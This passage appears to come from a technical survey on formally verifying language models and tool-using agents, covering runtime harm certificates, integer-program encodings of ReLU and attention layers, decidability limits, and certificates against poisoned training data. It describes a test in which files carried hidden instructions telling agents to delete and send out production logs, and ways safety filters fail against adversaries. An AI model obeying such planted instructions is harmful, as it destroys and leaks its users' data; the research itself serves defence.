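An exact calculation is therefore practical only if many histories share a state. For agents that use tools, a state can record a few facts about the task instead of the whole text. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), such facts might include whether the user has logged in or whether private data has leaked.

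Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) learn such a chain from records of an agent's runs in *ProbGuard*. Before each step, a model checker computes the probability that the agent will stay safe, and the software intervenes if that probability is too low. In simulated household tasks, adding a warning to the agent's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed about 80% as many tasks as it did without the warning. However, the chain describes one particular agent, so changing the language model requires new records. In a test on a driving system without a language model, they used 30 runs per scenario, which they acknowledge is well below what a certificate would require.

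### Bounding harm under any language model

Baheri and Wei's *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* models only how the environment responds to actions. The language model can choose any action that a filter doesn't block, and the agent can always stop and hand over to a person.

Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability of irreversible harm within k more actions, starting from state s. V₀ is 1 if the harm has already happened and 0 otherwise. For every other state in which the agent is still running,

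Vₖ(s) = the maximum, over permitted actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. States where the harm has happened keep the value 1, and the stopped state keeps the value 0.

Suppose an agent starts without write access to a company's files. Requesting access succeeds with probability 0.9. Once the agent has access, a delete command destroys the files with probability 0.8 and otherwise changes nothing. With one action left, the risk is 0 without access and 0.8 with it. With two actions left, the risk at the start is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. With three, it is 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.72 ≈ 0.94, because an agent that gains access on its first action can try to delete twice. These calculations don't use the language model's own probabilities. If the filter blocks the delete command and nothing else can destroy the files, the risk is zero.

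In practice the transition probabilities are unknown, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs and compute the worst case over all values consistent with the data. If the logs contain n uses of an action in some state, with m possible outcomes, the estimated probabilities may be off by a total of

β = √((2/n) · ln((2ᵐ − 2) · R/δ)),

where R is the number of combinations of state and action with uncertain outcomes, and δ is the permitted chance that the certificate is wrong. The worst case moves up to β/2 of the probability to the most dangerous outcome. With n = 1,000, m = 2, R = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is about 6%. An action that has never caused harm in 1,000 uses therefore still counts as up to 6% risky, if harm is on the list of possible outcomes. If the logs contain too few uses of an action, the method assumes the worst listed outcome.

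The guarantee holds only under several assumptions. The next state must depend only on the current state and action, and in the same way for every language model. Stopping must always be safe. Engineers must list every possible outcome of each action and, before looking at the logs, decide how many entries to use.

### Results with a filter

In a simulated grid where the true probabilities were known, a filter built from 12,000 logged runs had a certified risk of at most 0.072 within 16 steps. The exact worst-case risk was 0.009, so the certificate was sound but loose. The filter blocked about half of the available combinations of state and action. In 100 repetitions with new logs, the true risk never exceeded the certified bound.

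A second test used a simulated file system and logs from 4,000 runs of a careful agent that never came near the dangerous actions. A simpler method treated the observed frequencies as exact. It certified zero risk and blocked nothing, and an adversary then caused harm in every run. Baheri and Wei's filter blocked 4.2% of the combinations and prevented the adversary from causing harm in any run. The risk it certified was also zero to two decimal places. Logs alone rarely rule out an outcome that completely, so the figure probably depends heavily on the engineers' list of possible outcomes.

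They then put seven controllers behind the same filter, six of which used small Qwen2.5 language models. In about a quarter of the runs, a file contained hidden instructions to delete the production logs and send them out. None of the 1,050 runs with the filter ended in harm, whereas without it the share ranged from zero to 84.7%, depending on the controller. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 55.3% of its tasks with or without the filter. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 3.3% to 38.7% because the filter made it ask for confirmation before changing permissions.

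### Where the model and the system can differ

Both approaches calculate exact probabilities for a finite model, but that model may not match the system. A token tree can match the system very closely because its probabilities come from the network itself. But Wadhwa and colleagues found that two runs with the same settings classified three to six of the 300 prompts differently, because the software that runs the network returned slightly different probabilities each time. An interval computed from one run is therefore not quite guaranteed to hold for the next. The software that labels replies as safe or unsafe can also be wrong, as it can when probabilities are estimated by sampling.

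The match is harder to establish for agents. Baheri and Wei tested whether the previous state helped predict the next state once the current state and action were known. They found no detectable effect in the file system, but when they removed one fact from the state, the test detected a problem in four of seven cases. They point out that such a test can show that a set of facts is inadequate but can never prove it sufficient.

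Small errors in this assumption can raise the bound substantially. If the outcome probabilities for the same state and action can differ by a total of η depending on earlier events, the bound can rise by up to Tη/2 over T actions. The largest difference observed in the file system was 0.08, well within what chance would produce, but a true difference of that size could add 0.4 to the certified risk over ten actions.

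Conversations fit these assumptions less well than file systems do. A delete command has the same effect whichever model sends it, but a person's response depends on how a reply is worded. Two models that both "answer the question" may prompt different follow-up messages, so the transition probabilities would depend on the model, and replacing the model would invalidate the certificate. Dangerous advice also harms people through its words, so a short list of facts about the conversation would have to capture everything in those words that affects what happens next.

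## Encoding the neural network itself as an optimisation problem

Writing the network's arithmetic as the constraints of an optimisation problem lets a solver search over all permitted inputs at once. This approach is more direct than the voting certificates, which don't require knowledge of the model's weights, and token trees, which use only its output probabilities, one text at a time.

### A ReLU unit as linear constraints

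A neural network alternates between linear layers, which multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add the results, and simple nonlinear functions. Linear layers can go into an integer program unchanged. Of the nonlinear functions, verifiers best handle the rectified linear unit (ReLU), y = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Suppose x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. A single binary variable z then describes the unit exactly:

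y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u·z,  y ≤ x − l·(1 − z).

If z is 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal x, which the first allows only if x isn't negative. If z is 0, the first and third force y to be zero, and the second requires x to be zero or less. A unit whose input cannot change sign needs no binary variable, so narrowing the input ranges before solving makes the program smaller.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *MIBP-Cert*, use a network small enough to solve by hand. It has two inputs between 0 and 2, and its output is

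max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂).

Suppose this output is a harmful answer's lead over a safe one, and we want to prove that it never exceeds zero. Bounding each unit separately gives at most 2 for the first and at least 0 for the second, so the lead could be as high as 2. But the first unit reaches 2 only when x₁ is 2, and then the second is at least 2 as well. The relaxed integer program lowers the bound to 1. Branching on z settles the question, because the output is −x₁ − x₂ in one branch and −2x₂ in the other, and neither can be positive. (The figure for the relaxed program is not in the paper.)

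Each binary variable can double the number of cases. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks with linear constraints on their inputs and outputs. An attack is easy to check once found, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.

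A simple construction shows why exact verification is hard. Suppose a logic puzzle is made of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the network has one input between 0 and 1 for each letter. The expression max(0, a) − max(0, 2a − 1) is zero if a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. For inputs of 0 or 1, max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)) is zero only if the clause is true. A network with one layer of ReLU units can compute the sum of all these terms, which reaches zero only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast exact verifier could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, but solving these puzzles is a standard NP-hard problem.

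### Why attention is harder

Language models are transformers, which also contain attention layers that combine information from different tokens. An attention layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To score how relevant one token is to another, it multiplies the query of one by the key of the other, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values.

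When an attacker changes the input, the query and the key can both change, so the program has to multiply two variables, q and k. A ReLU becomes linear once the solver fixes the sign of its input, but a product stays nonlinear however often the solver splits the ranges. The solver can only bound the product between planes. If q and k both lie between 0 and 2, the tightest planes allow any value from 0 to 2 at q = k = 1, where the true product is 1. Halving both ranges cuts the largest error to a quarter but creates four cases. The solver can prove a property that holds with some margin, but it may never decide a borderline case.

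Shi and colleagues extend branch and bound to such functions, choosing split points in advance that keep the enclosures tight. Other verifiers don't branch. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) bounds a product from above with a weighted average of two planes. Any such average is valid because both planes are, so the method adjusts the weights by gradient descent until the proof succeeds or time runs out. On six-layer models, it certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could. A failed proof doesn't show that an attack exists.

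*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to bound a softmax-weighted average when the verifier knows only a range for each score. The worst case puts every score at one end of its range. To make the average as high as possible, for example, tokens with values above some cutoff get their highest scores and the rest get their lowest, so the verifier only has to try each possible cutoff. The paper also proves that no method can get a tighter bound from the ranges alone. The bound can still be loose, because the scores depend on the same input and cannot all reach their worst values together.

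The products are a more serious obstacle because they are hard to express in a convex optimisation problem. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) therefore uses bound propagation for attention networks.

### An exact program for a small attention network

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, replace softmax with sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero, with τ chosen so that the weights add up to 1. For scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5, τ is 0.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, whereas softmax would give about 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. Sparsemax is piecewise linear, so binary variables can describe it exactly. The products of queries and keys remain, so the result is a mixed integer program with quadratic constraints, which Gurobi can solve up to its numerical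 tolerances.

Their network warns drivers that a car is about to leave its lane, based on ten time steps of 14 measurements each. It has one layer, two attention heads and about 1,600 neurons. Although the attacker could change only the last time step, the program had about 2,500 binary variables. Runs on five test inputs averaged 2,367 seconds, and some stopped at the one-hour limit. Computing tighter ranges first, and searching outward from the original input in small steps, reduced the average to 223 seconds.

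Most of the binary variables come from sorting the scores to find τ. For n scores, sorting takes n² binary variables, and marking the scores above the threshold takes n more. Sorting seems unnecessary, because the sum of the weights falls steadily as τ rises, so only one τ makes it equal 1. The program could instead leave τ as an unknown and require the weights to add up to 1, which takes one binary variable per weight. For ten tokens and two heads, attention would then need 200 binary variables instead of 2,200. This simplification is not in the paper, and a smaller program isn't always faster to solve.

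Because the results were exact, Liao and colleagues could also compare transformers fairly with simpler networks that have no attention. At a smaller perturbation limit, they proved the simpler networks robust in all 100 tests and the transformers in only 69, although the transformers were generally more accurate.

### What no verifier can always decide

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study a basic question: given a transformer that accepts or rejects texts, is there any text that it accepts? If the transformer is a safety filter, this could mean asking whether any harmful message gets through. The answer depends on what one assumes about text length and numerical precision:

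| Text length | Numerical precision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| At most n, with n written as n marks | Any | NP-complete |
| At most n, with n written in binary digits | Any | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits, repeating position signals | In NEXPTIME |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits, any position signals | Decidable but NEXPTIME-hard |

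"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every transformer in the class. A NEXPTIME-hard problem may be decidable, but it has no fast general algorithm. NP-complete problems are widely believed to have none either, but this is unproven.

The undecidability proofs assume hard attention, which gives all the weight to the tokens with the highest score. They also assume that each token carries its position and the sum of all positions up to it, and that small ReLU networks process the scores. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), only softmax attention is widely used in practice, but it can imitate most kinds of hard attention. Switching to softmax therefore probably doesn't make the problem decidable.

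Real models accept only a limited amount of text, which makes the problem decidable. But with a limit of 256,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^1,200,000 possible inputs. Complexity theory measures time against the length of the problem statement, so the way the limit is written matters. Writing it as 256,000 marks makes it as long as the longest text, whereas writing it in binary takes only 18 digits. Fixing the number of bits used in the model's arithmetic has a similar effect to limiting the length, because it restricts what attention can distinguish in a very long text.

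These theorems are about algorithms that must work for every transformer in a class, so they don't establish how hard it is to verify one trained model on one prompt. The hard cases in the undecidability proof are transformers built by hand to solve tiling puzzles, and ordinary training may never produce anything like them. The collective voting program is also NP-hard, yet Gurobi solved it exactly for the two-class tasks. But nothing guarantees that trained models are easy to verify, and the solving times for the lane-departure network suggest that even very small ones can be hard.

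### Verifying a program instead of the weights

Another option is to verify a readable program that does the same job as a transformer. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, work with C-RASP, a small language whose programs count how often a condition has held so far in a text. For example, a C-RASP program can check brackets by counting them, accepting a text if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals match at the end.

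They translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and pass them to an existing model checker. The checker can prove statements about texts of every length, such as that one program accepts only texts that another also accepts. The general problem is undecidable, so some checks may never finish. On the benchmarks, however, the tool took at most 300 seconds to learn and verify each program.

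These proofs don't apply to any trained transformer. Jiang and colleagues learn their programs from examples by trial and error, because the known translations into C-RASP work only for idealised transformers. A developer could use a verified program in place of a model for a narrow task such as checking the format of a reply, but the proof wouldn't cover a neural network trained on the same examples.

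### Encoding the training process

Integer programs can also certify robustness to poisoned training data. MIBP-Cert calculates how far changes to the training data could move the model's weights, rather than treating a whole shard as compromised once one example in it changes. In the main experiments, the attacker may alter every training example but can change each measurement by only a small amount ε.

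The method encodes one complete training step as an optimisation problem: the network's output, the error, the gradient (which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight) and the updated weights. The problem is bilinear because the weights are variables and are multiplied by other variables. The solver finds the lowest and highest value each weight can take after the step, and the next step starts from these ranges. Each step is exact, but the method as a whole is not, because the ranges allow combinations of weights that no single attack could produce.

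Earlier methods also compute ranges, but they lose track of the link between a weight and its own update. Suppose a weight lies between 1 and 2, and the training step subtracts a tenth of it. The new weight is 0.9 times the old one, so it lies between 0.9 and 1.8. A method that treats the weight and the subtracted amount as unrelated gets a range from 0.8 to 1.9. After 20 steps, the exact range has shrunk to a width of about 0.12, while the other has grown to 6.7. (This example is not in the paper.)

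Lorenz and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones on a standard toy task, separating two interlocking half-moons of points. The table gives the share of test points for which each method guaranteed the correct answer:

| Largest change to a measurement | Interval bounds | Interval and linear bounds | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.9% | 83.8% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.2% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
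| 0.01 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 81.4% |

The extra precision matters only for larger changes. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements per patient, MIBP-Cert guaranteed 94% of the answers at ε = 0.001, compared with 83% for interval bounds. At ε = 0.01, the figures were 51% and 38%.

The program can also represent unusual kinds of bad data, such as the questions some people skipped in a health survey of 714 older adults. Lorenz and colleagues let each missing answer take any valid value, and proved that this could not change 95.8% of the model's predictions. Many of those predictions were still wrong, because the model's accuracy was only 56.3% even when the data were assumed to be accurate.

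The networks were tiny: the half-moon network had 102 weights, and the largest in the timing tests had 152. The breast cancer network would have 662 if it used the default design of two layers and 20 neurons. One pass through the half-moon data took 19 seconds at the smallest ε, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for the earlier methods. In the timing tests, increasing the number of weights from 27 to 152 raised the time for one pass from 0.75 to 27.7 seconds.

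Each training step requires solving two optimisation problems per weight. Ghitu and Wicker's tool-choosing ensemble trained only small adapters on each shard, but even an adapter with a million weights would require two million problems per step, each covering the whole language model and every example in the batch. This method therefore cannot feasibly compute exact thresholds for language-model shards, although looser bounds on how far an adapter can move might still improve on the assumption that one change is enough to control a shard's vote.

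### Proofs based on how a model works

A general-purpose solver does not use any understanding of what a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) first work out how a model does its task, then use that knowledge to shorten a proof of its performance. They trained 151 small transformers to read a list of numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one softmax attention layer with a single head and no ReLU layers.

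The trained models all work in much the same way. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copy whatever they attend to, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

Checking every list of four numbers is feasible, but there are about 10³⁶ lists of 20, which is too many to check. Because attention takes a weighted average, the shorter proof only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last in the list (whose query sets the attention) and one other. If the model is right for each smaller number when that number fills the remaining places, it is also right for any mixture of them. With some worst-case assumptions about order, this leaves roughly five million cases for lists of 20.

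| Method | 4 numbers: operations | 4 numbers: guaranteed accuracy | 20 numbers: operations | 20 numbers: guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2¹⁴⁸ | not feasible |
| Check lists with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2²⁴ | 56.1% |

The 88.4% bound took less than two minutes to compute, while checking every list would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. Sampling gives an estimated accuracy of about 99.5% on lists of 20, so the bound is sound but not tight. Unlike the other guarantees here, it covers average accuracy over all lists and doesn't certify any particular list.

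The shortest proofs lose accuracy because they simplify parts of the model and must assume the worst case for what they leave out. When Gross, Agrawal and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They expect the same problem in other networks. Errors could build up across a language model's many layers, and nobody has a comparably complete account of how a language model works.

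### The largest transformers so far

The annual neural network verification competition gives the best view of what verifiers can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won the July 2026 edition. This verifier combines branch and bound with fast bounds computed on a GPU, and it includes the method of Shi and colleagues for products. Its developers use a mixed integer program only for smaller networks.

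One of the competition's benchmarks, vit_2023, consists of image-classifying transformers with fewer than 100,000 parameters each. These are probably the largest transformers on which a branching verifier has settled robustness questions. But branching on softmax and products doesn't always end with an answer, so it doesn't meet a strict definition of exact verification. The largest transformer with an exact encoding seems to be the lane-departure network, which is smaller, with 1,600 neurons.

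Incomplete verifiers can handle larger models. The largest standard model that Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested has six layers of width 512, or roughly nine million weights without the word embeddings. It only labels short reviews as positive or negative, and the attacker may change only the numbers that represent a single word. Casadio and colleagues were the first to use a complete verifier based on logical constraints for language tasks, but it checks a classifier that receives each sentence as a list of numbers. Very few of the lists in a verified region correspond to real sentences that a user could type.

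When a verifier stops without an answer, it is often unclear whether the network has a weakness or the verifier isn't good enough. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) addresses this with networks that are robust by design, including some with attention layers in which the order of the scores cannot change. If a verifier can't certify one of these networks, the limitation is in the verifier.

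Even an exact proof depends on how computers round numbers, because most verifiers are built for perfect arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds every result. Ladner and colleagues had to write new rules for attacks that succeed in the verifier's calculation but fall just short when the network runs. Under the 2026 rules, such an attack still earned points if the output fell short by no more than 0.0001, but it didn't count as evidence against another tool's proof.

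### An estimate for a one-billion-parameter model

The following estimate of the exact program's size assumes a small language model with 16 layers of width 2,048, each with 8,192 ReLU units and 16 attention heads. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the model has about a billion parameters. Real models of this size use softmax and smoother functions than ReLU, so an exact encoding with binary variables requires replacing both. The estimate also assumes that each turn has 100 tokens from the user and 100 from the model, and that the attacker can change the conversation from the first token.

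Every token passes through 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 ReLU units, and each may need a binary variable. With the shorter encoding of sparsemax, attention needs one binary variable for every pair of tokens in each of the 256 heads. A token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so n tokens form n(n + 1)/2 pairs.

| Turns | Tokens | ReLU units | Attention, shorter encoding | Attention, with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
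| 1 | 200 | 26 million | 5 million | 0.7 billion |
| 3 | 600 | 79 million | 46 million | 19 billion |
| 10 | 2,000 | 262 million | 512 million | 684 billion |
| 20 | 4,000 | 524 million | 2 billion | 5.5 trillion |

The number of variables for ReLU units grows in proportion to the length of the conversation, while the number for attention grows with the square of the length, or with its cube if the program sorts the attention scores. Without sorting, attention needs more variables than the ReLU units after about 1,000 tokens, or five turns.

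These figures are for a fixed reply, such as one particular harmful text. Solving the program then shows whether some permitted change to the user's messages makes every token of that text the model's first choice. If the program also covers other replies, it needs up to 50,000 more variables for each token that can vary, one for each word in the vocabulary.

If the attacker can change only the latest message, the earlier tokens keep their values and need no variables. The tenth turn then takes about 124 million binary variables, instead of 774 million for all ten turns. Tight ranges would remove more binary variables by fixing the sign of many units. But even if they removed 99% of those in a one-turn conversation, about 310,000 would remain, more than 100 times as many as in the lane-departure program. The solver would also have to handle about 1.3 billion products of two variables for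 that turn. If the attacker can poison the training data, the program becomes larger still, because the model's weights also become variables.
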